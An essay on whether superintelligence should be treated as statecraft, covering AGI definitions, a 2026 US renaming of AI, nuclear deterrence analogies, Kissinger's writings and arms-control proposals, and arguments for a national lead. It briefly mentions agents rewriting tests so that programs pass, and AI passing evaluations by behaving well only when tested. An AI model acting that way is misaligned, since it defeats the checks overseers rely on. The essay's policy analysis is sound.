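# Should superintelligence be treated as a question of statecraft?

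## What superintelligence and statecraft mean in this debate

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that would be far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A group of strategists argues that governments should approach it much as they once approached nuclear weapons, because it would affect war, the balance of power between states and how people come to know the world. The best known of them are Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, who died in 2023, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Many AI researchers disagree. Some think the real danger is machines that no government could control. Others think the strategists overrate the technology, or repeat a story that suits the companies selling it. Much of the disagreement comes from words with more than one meaning, and "superintelligence" gained a new official meaning in the United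 States in September 2026.

### Superintelligence, AGI and frontier labs

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for about two decades, but they don't meet this definition because they excel at only one task. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise reserves the term for systems that far surpass people across a broad range of abilities, rather than in a few narrow domains.

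Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means the step before superintelligence, when AI matches people across most cognitive work. There is less agreement on which people it must match and how to test this. *From AGI to ASI* uses the median human as its standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which Hendrycks also co-wrote, uses a well-educated adult and proposes giving AI systems the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give people. A score of 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the whole approach, arguing that human cognition is not general either, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead.

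The choice of definition affects policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes AGI as a family of related concepts and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about dates to differing definitions. Some forecasters watch for AI that can do all of AI research, others for a measurable jump in the economy. A government that fears a rival's sudden leap should care most about the automation of research, since a company that achieved it could use its own models to build better ones, while a government worried about gradual economic decline would look at output. An agreement between two governments to "limit AGI" would settle very little until they chose a definition.

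Current models do not meet the definition of superintelligence. The best of them outdo nearly everyone at some hard tasks but fall short of a competent employee at others, so they lack the breadth the definition requires. This unevenness also blurs the boundary between AGI and superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* points out that the first system to match people in every area will already be superhuman in many of them.

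A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. The US government built the atomic bomb and owned it from the start, but a statesman who wants to influence frontier AI has to deal with private firms as well as foreign powers.

### The American renaming of AI

In US official language since September 2026, "Super Intelligence" or "SI" simply means AI. It does not mean AI that surpasses people.

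The usage comes from President Donald Trump. In September he polled followers on Truth Social, his social network, about what to call the technology, and "superior intelligence" won at least one poll. On September 22 he told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made AI "sound fake", and that American documents would use "super" from then on. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, noted that the term already referred to intelligence beyond human capabilities and that it was unclear whether Trump meant that. The timing suggests a simpler motive, which was to improve AI's image as protests over data centers and worry about jobs grew. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had also just issued public warnings about the technology, and Trump compared such warnings to a hoax in the same speech.

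A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), federal agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, while statutes, regulations and existing contracts keep the old one. The order takes its definition from the existing statute on AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, and so would include a program that recommends films. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*, 2026), so the official meaning may still change.

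Compliance with Trump's rebranding of AI as superintelligence has been patchy. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that introduces a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near real superintelligence. Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy".

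The confusion can change what a sentence means. On September 23, the day after the UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) makes clear that they meant one type of AI, but in the White House's vocabulary, a ban on superintelligence would outlaw all AI. Readers can also make the opposite mistake. Washington and Beijing agreed that month to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI at large. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls them the AI Dialogue. An American reader could wrongly conclude that the two powers were negotiating over machines smarter than any human.

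In *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (2026), Steven Cash, a former CIA officer, reads more into the new vocabulary. He argues that "artificial" describes a thing people made and can therefore govern, while "superior" describes a hierarchy with people at the bottom. His argument has some force as a comment on presidential rhetoric, but the legal text doesn't support it, because the borrowed definition still describes machines working toward human objectives. The debate over statecraft concerns superintelligence in the older, narrower sense.

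### Statecraft and its Cold War vocabulary

Statecraft is the use of diplomacy, force, alliances and economic pressure for a state's ends. All four already appear in AI policy or in proposals for it. Governments hold talks about AI. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and it has gathered partners into Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain. Hendrycks and his co-authors discuss sabotaging a rival's AI project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers.

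Most of the terms in the debate come from nuclear strategy. *Deterrence* means preventing an act by threatening harm greater than the act's expected gain. For example, the United States kept nuclear forces so that Soviet leaders would expect to lose more than they could gain by invading Western Europe. The threat has to be believable as well as large, because a rival who sees a one in ten chance that it is real will give the threatened harm only about a tenth of its full weight.

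A *first strike* is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. American planners in the 1970s worried that large Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles in their silos. A *second strike* is retaliation with whatever weapons survive, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept missile submarines hidden at sea to preserve that ability. When each side is sure it can launch a second strike, they are in a state of *mutual assured destruction* (MAD), in which any attacker would be destroyed in retaliation. By around 1970, neither superpower could attack the other without losing its own cities. The term *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM) deliberately echoes MAD and refers to a proposed condition in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for superintelligence.

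Two sides can keep arming even when deterrence is stable. In a *security dilemma*, one state's precautions look like threats to another, which then arms in response. When the Soviet Union built missile defenses around Moscow in the 1960s, American planners responded by fitting several warheads to each missile, which alarmed the Soviets.

Three further terms describe ways of limiting the danger. *Arms control* is agreement between rivals to restrict their weapons while they remain rivals, as when the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers in 1972. *Verification* is checking that the parties are keeping an agreement. Under a 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles, for example, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory to monitor what left it. *Nonproliferation* means keeping a weapon from spreading to new owners. Its main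 instrument is a 1968 treaty in which most countries promised never to build nuclear weapons.

The language of statecraft often rests on assumptions about nuclear weapons that may not hold for superintelligence. An inspector can count missile launchers, but a trained AI model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Nuclear strategists could also assume that a warhead, having no aims of its own, would do what its owner wanted. Whether a superintelligence would do so is one of the main disputes.

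### Three claims inside one phrase

Treating superintelligence "as statecraft" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about the phrase often defend one meaning while attacking another.

The *descriptive claim* is that states will treat superintelligence as a matter of power, whether or not they ought to. Recent American policy fits this claim well. The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order from November 2025, describes the country as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. A second order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ties leadership in AI to national security and to "dominance across many domains". Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that in October 2026 Trump put the Director of National Intelligence,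 Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". This gave the job to the head of the intelligence agencies rather than to a science or commerce official.

The reaction to the warnings of September 2026 is perhaps stronger evidence than any order. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for stricter regulation of frontier AI. Trump dismissed fears of catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while China's leadership and Chinese-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" to help the United States. Both governments treated a statement about safety as a move in their rivalry. The rhetoric cooled within weeks, though, and all of this evidence concerns AI as it exists now. It makes the descriptive claim about superintelligence likely but doesn't prove it or show whether the governments were right.

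The *practical claim* is that handling superintelligence requires the tools of statecraft. The main argument for it is that domestic law does not apply abroad. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Such a regulator could halt a release in San Francisco but would have no authority over a lab in Beijing. If a single lab anywhere could cause the danger, somebody has to persuade, pay or pressure foreign governments, and that is the work of diplomats. One can reject the practical claim by arguing that AI is ordinary enough for ordinary regulation, or that no tool would work once superintelligence existed.

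The *priority claim* is the much stronger view that rivalry between states should come before other concerns, such as safety, knowledge or who owns the technology. Trump came close to it at the United Nations, where he presented the contest with China as one that America must win and said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council the next day that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. There is a serious argument for the priority claim. If the first state to build superintelligence could dictate terms to everyone else, then every other goal would depend on which state that was. But the argument holds only if the first state would gain that power and would stay in command of what it had built.

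None of the three claims follows from the one before it. States may treat something as a contest when they would do better not to, as in the security dilemma. The step people most often take without noticing is from the practical claim to the priority claim. An engineer might believe that superintelligence would probably escape human control. She wants Washington and Beijing to sign a treaty that caps the size of new models, to send inspectors into each other's data centers, and to deny chips to any country that refuses to join. These are all acts of statecraft, so she accepts the practical claim. But she rejects the priority claim. She would give up America's lead to get the treaty, because she thinks the lead is worthless if nobody can control the result.

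*Superintelligence Strategy* is harder to classify. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make the descriptive claim outright when they write that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Their call for a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness is a form of the practical claim. But they want to deter any state's bid for dominance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that winning comes first.

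The main positions in the debate combine the claims differently. Kissinger held that AI would change how people understand the world as well as how states compete, and that the leading powers should seek limits on it as they once did on nuclear arms. Advocates of a national lead want the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence first because they expect the winner to set the terms for everyone else. Defenders of MAIM think that rivals would never let anyone win such a race, and that a mutual threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Other researchers fear loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. They reply that even the state that got there first would not be in charge. A last group disagrees with the strategists about what kind of technology AI is. They expect it to spread slowly through economies and armies,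 as earlier technologies did, and suspect that talk of a race mostly benefits the companies competing to build it.

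## Kissinger's argument about knowledge, world order and arms control

Kissinger became interested in artificial intelligence by chance, in his nineties. At a conference around 2015, he was about to skip a session on AI when Schmidt, whom he didn't know well, urged him to attend. The speaker described a program that had taught itself the board game Go through practice and would soon challenge the world's best players. Kissinger wrote about AI until he died, first about what such machines would do to human understanding and only later about arms control.

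### The 2018 essay

In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (The Atlantic, 2018), Kissinger based his argument on the history of the printing press. Printing spread the results of observation and argument, and over time reason replaced religious doctrine as the main way Europeans explained the world. Kissinger held that the modern international order grew out of that change. This matters for statecraft because, if the order between states depends on how people acquire knowledge, a machine that changes how they do so could unsettle that order.

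Kissinger thought AI was a change on the same scale as the Enlightenment, but in the reverse order. The Enlightenment began with ideas, which a technology then spread. With AI the technology came first, and he called it a "potentially dominating technology in search of a guiding philosophy".

One of Kissinger's three concerns was that AI would produce unintended results, mainly by misreading instructions whose context it lacked rather than by rebelling. His example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed for friendly conversation but that soon began making racist and sexist remarks. Some technologists blamed poor design. Kissinger replied that a deeper difficulty remained because people disagree about what counts as offensive.

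Kissinger also worried that AI would achieve what people asked of it but change them in the process. People had played Go partly to learn ways of thinking that they could use elsewhere, whereas AlphaGo, the program that beat the champions, was trained only to win. Someone who copies the machine's moves or accepts its results may lose the habit of thinking that made the game worth playing.

Kissinger's main concern in his later work was that AI would give correct answers without reasons. Societies have always explained the world to themselves through religion, reason, history or ideology. He asked what would happen to societies if machines reached conclusions that people could not explain, and they could no longer interpret the world in terms meaningful to them.

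In the same essay, he complained that governments, if they dealt with AI at all, would study its uses for security and intelligence and neglect "the transformation of the human condition". He wanted a presidential commission of eminent thinkers, and he wanted AI to be a national priority, mainly so that someone would connect it to the humanistic tradition. Strategists now cite Kissinger as the founder of their approach, but one of his objections in 2018 was to the narrow security view of AI.

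### Whether AI sets its own objectives

Much of the alarm in Kissinger's 2018 essay came from his claim that automation deals with means while AI deals with ends, because "it establishes its own objectives". His main example, AlphaZero, contradicts this. The program, built by Google's lab DeepMind, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its designers scored each game as a win, a draw or a loss, and the program adjusted itself to raise its score. The startling sacrifices it discovered were means to an end that DeepMind had set, winning at chess. Kissinger partly conceded the point a few paragraphs later when he wrote that AI would probably win "any game assigned to it".

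A year later he had dropped the claim. In *The Metamorphosis* (2019), Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher wrote that AI "does not have independently developed intent or goals". Kissinger's spoken remarks show more clearly what he was trying to say. In September 2018, at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, he talked about machines that might choose goals "as they go along" while people believe the machines are only carrying out the original design. In a Council on Foreign Relations lecture in 2021, he said that a computer working toward a shared objective might interpret the best means a little differently from its owners, and that after five years this small deviation could have become a very large gap.

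Later systems make this weaker claim easier to defend. A large language model has no goal as clear as checkmate. Developers first train it to predict text and then reward the answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, so the reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want. They also use these models as agents, which get a broad task and choose the steps themselves. An agent told to make a program pass its tests has to set intermediate goals that nobody listed, and researchers have found some agents rewriting the tests instead of fixing the program. Schmidt gave an older example of the same problem at the 2021 lecture. A social media company wants revenue, so its algorithm maximizes attention. The algorithm then favors outrage, which holds attention best, without anyone at the company having to ask for it.

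People still supply the training and the task, so the sentence from 2018 is still wrong as a description of AI. But Kissinger's argument works without it if a machine pursuing an assigned goal can end up doing something its owners never chose.

### What the later books and essays add

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher first extended the argument to war in *The Metamorphosis*. Nuclear arms control depended on disclosure, because each side had to reveal enough for the other to count its weapons. With AI, they argued, a state gains an advantage when its rivals don't know what it has, and would give up that advantage by negotiating. They also asked whether fear of weapons of unknown power would tempt states to strike first.

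Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher developed this argument in *The Age of AI* (2021). Gardels quotes the book's main proposals in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*. A general could locate and count missile silos, but a cyberattack can come from an address that nobody can trace, so neither side can say how much superiority would make it safe. *The Age of AI* proposes that leaders of rival states speak regularly and explain their doctrines to each other, and that nuclear powers make sure nobody can hack their warning and command systems. It also calls for states to agree in advance on ways to slow a crisis down, so that people rather than machines decide whether to use advanced weapons. The major AI powers should keep the most destructive uses out of other hands, if necessary by the threat of force.

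Kissinger said at the Council on Foreign Relations that a technological edge "is not in itself decisive" unless its holder knows what it is for, and that no country would accept another's monopoly on a major technology. Schmidt, at the same event, was closer to the advocates of a national lead, saying that if machines smarter than people arrived, "you'd want to make sure that our country gets there first". Kissinger had also said in 2018 that he would never want China to be militarily stronger than the United States, but he wanted a steady dialogue alongside military strength.

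*ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* (2023), which the same three authors wrote for The Wall Street Journal, states the argument about knowledge most clearly. It argues that Enlightenment science advanced in steps that others could test and teach, so people who learned that something was true usually learned why, whereas AI adds to human knowledge without adding to human understanding.

Kissinger's favorite example was halicin, an antibiotic that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found by having a neural network screen chemical compounds. He said in 2021 that they knew it worked but not why, which overstates the mystery. The MIT team proposed that halicin kills bacteria by disrupting the electrical gradient across their membranes, though they could not fully explain how the network had picked it out. Scientists can often work backwards from a machine's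 answer to a reason, as they did here, and mathematicians can check a machine's proof line by line even when they find it hard to see the idea behind it. The gap Kissinger described between having an answer and understanding it is real, but further work can close at least some of it. His argument depends more on how much of the gap can be closed, and how fast, than on whether it exists.

For the 2023 essay, Kissinger and his co-authors asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology. One title was real but had the wrong date, and the model had made up the rest. They expected fluent answers like these to make people overconfident, and they called for training and strong cultural norms so that people would learn "to challenge rather than obey". They also expected power to concentrate, because only a few firms and superpowers could afford the best models. The essay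 is less convincing where it suggests, from a loose reading of quantum physics, that machine observation might alter reality, but its argument doesn't depend on that claim.

*Genesis* (2024), by Kissinger, Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft, came out a year after Kissinger's death. According to Losey's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, Schmidt said that Kissinger led the writing and finished the last chapter in the week before he died. The Washington Times (2024) reported that his co-authors completed the manuscript afterwards, so it is hard to know how much of any passage is his.

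*Genesis* deals directly with superintelligence. It expects several superintelligent systems rather than a single supreme one, and it foresees "a security dilemma of existential nature" in the period before the first arrives. It also gives companies more attention than the earlier works do. Coleman (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, considers this perhaps the book's most compelling insight. By his account, the book asks whether companies with so much influence should count as partly sovereign powers.

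*Genesis* differs most from *The Age of AI* on control. The 2021 book insisted that people make the final decisions about advanced weapons. *Genesis*, in passages that Losey quotes, argues that only AI will be able to manage some of the risks of AI, including in diplomacy and defense. It expresses the hope that states will accept a machine as an impartial third party, much as a divorcing couple accepts a mediator, and suggests that AI systems could maintain a balance of power better than statesmen can. It also says that people should keep "the power of conscious choice". These two aims are hard to reconcile, because a government that can't follow the mediator's reasoning has to take its rulings on trust. The same book warns, in words that Publishers Weekly quotes, against "a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority".

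*Genesis* states a firmer preference that no AI surpassing human intellect be allowed to emerge unless its values are properly aligned with those of humanity. It says that training a machine to understand people and then hoping for its respect is unlikely to work. A review on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write, found the book frustratingly vague about such dangers. The reviewer still thought it somewhat important, because Kissinger's reputation would lead some political and military leaders to take the risks more seriously.

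### Two critics of the argument about knowledge

In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, the philosopher Yuk Hui (2019) denies that the Enlightenment has ended. He describes it as both a political and an intellectual movement, which spread through European ships, maps and weapons. He argues that modern technology carried the belief in one universal reason around the world, and that AI continues that process. Hui thinks the trouble is that this process has put every society on a single timeline toward superintelligence, where all are judged by their progress in Western technology. He also asks why Kissinger's warning about philosophy should end with a call for an American national effort, and whose history and philosophy Kissinger wanted engineers to learn.

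Hui's alternative is "technodiversity", in which different cultures develop technology from their own ideas about nature and the human place in it. He explains this using the physics definition of acceleration as a change in velocity. Velocity includes direction as well as speed, so a society can accelerate by changing direction.

Kissinger has a good answer to the first objection. Even if human reason built the machine, a person who accepts its result without understanding it no longer relies on their own reason, the part of the Enlightenment he feared losing. *Genesis* also partly agrees with Hui on universal values. According to The Washington Times, it says that no culture should dictate the morality of the machines on which another relies, and that AI would have to learn different rules in each country.

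Kissinger and Hui disagree about diversity. Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations that he wanted to prevent cultures from developing "totally different views of artificial intelligence", because their systems would then interact with less human control. Hui sees such divergence as the way out of the race. His argument is weak on security. He concedes that China or Russia would lose its competitive edge by slowing down, but he doesn't explain how a society that chose another direction would protect itself from those that stayed in the race.

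Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, admired the 2018 essay but thought *The Age of AI* had abandoned it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope* (2021), he accused the book of technological determinism. *The Age of AI* calls the advance of AI inevitable and warns that people who resist it "merely cede the future" to braver ones. It uses Kant's teaching that human knowledge has limits to prepare readers for machines that perceive what people cannot. Rotenberg answered that Kant's motto for the Enlightenment was to have the courage to use one's own understanding. He argued that a society that accepts machine judgments without explanation is going back to an age of faith, with engineers as its priests. Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman, reviewing the book, objected more to the commercial interests that such talk serves.

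Rotenberg also had a practical objection to the proposal to license AI systems that proved proficient in tests, much as people earn licenses. A system can pass by behaving well only during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did when they detected an emissions test.

The charge of determinism largely holds. *The Metamorphosis* contains the line about ceding the future in almost the same words and also calls the AI revolution "unstoppable". Kissinger's solo essay contains nothing so categorical. It is harder to show that he wanted people to submit to machines. Glenn (2023), who reviewed the book for the US Army War College, took the opposite message from it, that people control the development of AI and are responsible for making it fit acceptable values. The passages on keeping weapons under human control support Glenn's reading, and the 2023 ChatGPT essay calls for the habit of questioning that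 Rotenberg had found missing.

Rotenberg's sense that Kissinger's priorities had shifted is also partly right. Three days after publishing his review, Rotenberg asked Kissinger at the Council on Foreign Relations how the United States could advance democratic values through its AI policy. Kissinger replied that a government's first objective toward other governments had to be security, so that none of them gained a dominant position. He said values were very important, but he didn't yet know how to approach them. This answer is compatible with the 2018 essay because he was speaking only of relations between states, but it does show that he thought he had something definite to offer on security and not yet on values.

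### The plan for AI arms control

In October 2023, weeks before his death, Kissinger published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in Foreign Affairs with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist. They argued that nuclear history offered the best available guidance for AI, although they thought the differences between AI and nuclear weapons were at least as important as the similarities.

Their main lesson from that history is that enemies can find common interests while remaining enemies. In 1946 the United States proposed to transfer sole ownership of its atomic weapons to a United Nations authority, and the Soviet Union refused. The two arsenals later grew to more than 60,000 weapons. American intelligence estimated in 1962 that even after a successful American first strike, Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans. Yet neither government wanted other states to acquire the bomb,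 or terrorists or rogue officers to seize one, so they told each other how they guarded their weapons. They banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere while each was still trying to get ahead of the other. Once both accepted that they could not escape mutual vulnerability, they also limited their missiles and missile defenses. Almost eight decades after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons.

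Kissinger and Allison named three differences that make AI harder to control.

- Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies lead in AI, and firms competing with one another will give too little weight to the national interest.
- AI is digital, and its deployment is much harder to observe than that of nuclear weapons.
- Nuclear arms control took decades, but AI is moving too fast for long negotiations. States need to agree on limits before they build AI into their defenses and before machines start to set their own objectives, which some experts then expected within five years.

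They proposed domestic measures first. Each company able to train the largest models would set up a group to study the human and geopolitical consequences of its work. A national commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the military and intelligence would propose mandatory safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before a model's release. President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, would meet privately to explain how each judged the dangers, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting risks. An advisory group of American and Chinese scientists would prepare further talks. Formal negotiations would come later, first among the countries with advanced AI, and would aim to create an international agency like the one that inspects civilian nuclear programs.

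Biden and Xi did meet that November, and they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The main strength of Kissinger and Allison's plan is that it was modest enough for two suspicious governments to begin. Its weakest part is verification. They say that AI is hard to observe but never quite explain how either side would know that the other was keeping its word. They come near an answer when they ask for continuous monitoring of the computing power needed to train large models, because that power comes from chips in buildings, which are much easier to count than software.

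The plan also left open what the two powers should limit. Allison and Schmidt were more specific at a Harvard event a year later, summarized in Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024). They thought the United States and China could agree to keep people in charge of decisions to use weapons, and to keep AI that improves itself under strict human governance. Schmidt added that past a certain point nobody would know what the systems were doing, "and we should stop".

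### Whether a great power can give up a dangerous technology

In 2023, Kissinger and Allison rejected the idea of stopping AI development. They argued that Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's proposal for a global governing body all repeated ideas that had failed in the nuclear age, because each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They claimed that no great power had ever forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Even Britain and France had built their own nuclear weapons while under American protection.

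Kissinger's own career includes two awkward cases, the first of which is biological weapons. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) reports that both superpowers had advanced programs by the late 1960s. The American program had a laboratory in Maryland and an open-air test site in Utah, and it had reached fruition after 25 years. Kissinger was then national security adviser to President Richard Nixon. Documents at the National Security Archive show that he and his staff were convinced of the need for a review, which began in May 1969. That November Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, a decision the State Department's Office of the Historian calls "unilateral". Kissinger signed the memorandum that put it into effect. The United States destroyed its entire stockpile over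 the next three years and kept only defensive research.

The United States gave up these weapons after developing them, rather than forgoing them, so Kissinger and Allison's claim is still literally true. But this distinction does little to support their argument, because a great power that can abandon a working weapon after 25 years of investment can presumably also decide not to build one.

A stronger defense is that the Soviet Union cheated after the United States stopped, as opponents of an AI pause can fairly point out. The Soviets signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then secretly ran a program larger than the one the Americans had closed. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program only in 1992.

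But the United States was not defeated or blackmailed as a result, and it did not return to making biological weapons in the 1980s, when it was openly accusing the Soviets of cheating. It could hold back because it had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. It also had doubts about biological weapons themselves. Nixon said they had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had argued to Kissinger that they were also cheap, so an American program would mainly show weaker states how to threaten the United States.

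The second case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which Kissinger helped to negotiate. Each superpower feared that the other's missile defenses would make its own deterrent useless. They agreed to limit these defenses to a few sites and not to develop, test or deploy versions based at sea, in the air or in space. Kissinger and Allison list the treaty among the successes of arms control without noticing that it complicates their claim about history. They could reply that the restraint was mutual and that satellites could verify it, so neither side was giving up something its rival was free to build. The treaty also lasted only until 2002, when the United States withdrew.

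But that reply narrows their case against a pause. If the claim about history covers only one-sided restraint, it does not count against a pause that both powers accept and can verify, and the open letter Musk signed in 2023 asked for a pause that was verifiable and included all key actors. If the claim also covers agreed restraint, the ABM Treaty is a counterexample.

The two cases do support the more limited claim that great powers give up a dangerous technology when they can check on their rivals or stay safe without it. Both conditions would be hard to meet for superintelligence. There may be no equivalent of the nuclear arsenal that protected the United States after 1969, and a government that expected the first superintelligence to give its owner command over everyone else would have little reason to trust a promise it could not verify. Nixon's doubts about biological weapons give some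 reason to expect restraint, however, because a government has much less to lose by renouncing a weapon it does not expect to control.

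## The case for keeping a national lead

Advocates of a national lead think it is safer for the United States to stay well ahead in AI than to rely on a rival's promises. Their argument has four steps:

1. Superintelligence may arrive soon.
2. Whoever has it first will gain great power over everyone else.
3. An authoritarian state must not be first.
4. So democracies should stay ahead, and use their lead to set the terms on which others get the technology.

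Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for all four in his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), especially in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*.

### What each step needs

Aschenbrenner extended trends in computing power, spending and algorithms, and expected AI that could do any remote job by about 2027, according to the *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Such AI could also do AI research, and he thought it would produce vastly superhuman systems roughly a year later. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that powerful AI was likely within a year or two if models kept improving as they grew. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations allows three to five years on the same condition, but adds that superintelligence "is not a given". Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's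 Receipts* checks the 2024 forecasts against later events and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, which is a problem for the argument because its last step is political.

Aschenbrenner supports the second step with the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers, but its weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

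Aschenbrenner then supposes that billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year would then bring at least ten years' worth of new weapons, so a state two or three years ahead in superintelligence would have the same advantage over its rival that the coalition had over Iraq. He thinks this would be enough to find and destroy even a nuclear arsenal. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on a speed-up nobody has observed, and he concedes that unknown frictions could slow progress.

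The third step is that a dictator could use such power to make his rule permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to obey. In Romania in 1989 the army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu's rule collapsed within days. Aschenbrenner fears that robotic forces and near-perfect lie detection would remove this check. He wants to preserve a system in which people can find and correct their mistakes. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, and he doesn't base the argument on the superiority of American values.

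By the same reasoning, an American president with an army of obedient machines could also escape correction. Aschenbrenner admits that anyone would find the temptation hard to resist, and he puts his hope in the checks and balances of the US Constitution. So the third step holds only if American institutions would restrain the owner of a superintelligence better than the Chinese Communist Party would restrain itself. That is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than that superintelligence would be safe in democratic hands.

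The fourth step in Aschenbrenner's case is to use the lead to negotiate with China. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted nonproliferation and safety rules. His model is the nuclear bargain, in which the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear power if they agreed not to build bombs.

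In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy, until its worst adversaries were so isolated that they were better off taking the same bargain. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is against America's interests, whatever one thinks of its rivals.

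Chinese leaders would see the two offers very differently. Aschenbrenner's would let the Communist Party stay in power. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently dominant and information services that autocracies can't block. Chinese leaders remember 1991 as the year the Soviet Union collapsed, so they would probably treat that offer as a demand for surrender and take large risks to avoid it.

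Aschenbrenner's offer would be easier for China to accept, but China would have less reason to believe it. Once the United States could overpower China at will, nothing would force it to keep a promise of noninterference, and a larger lead would make the promise less credible. The United States could reduce this problem by making the deal earlier, while China could still do it serious harm, but Aschenbrenner wants to wait until the contest is nearly over.

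### Washington's versions

The US government had accepted much of Aschenbrenner's conclusion before he wrote, for less dramatic reasons. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by Schmidt. Its *Final Report* (2021) warned that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. The commissioners saw a contest of values as well as power, and pointed to China's use of AI for surveillance. They wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip manufacturing. But they wrote that AI was not a single breakthrough and that the competition was unlike the race to the moon.

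The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) uses the comparison that the commissioners had rejected, calling on the United States and its allies to win in AI as America won the space race. It argues, mainly on commercial grounds, that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's technical standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan would cut regulation, speed up the construction of data centers and power plants, and sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software.

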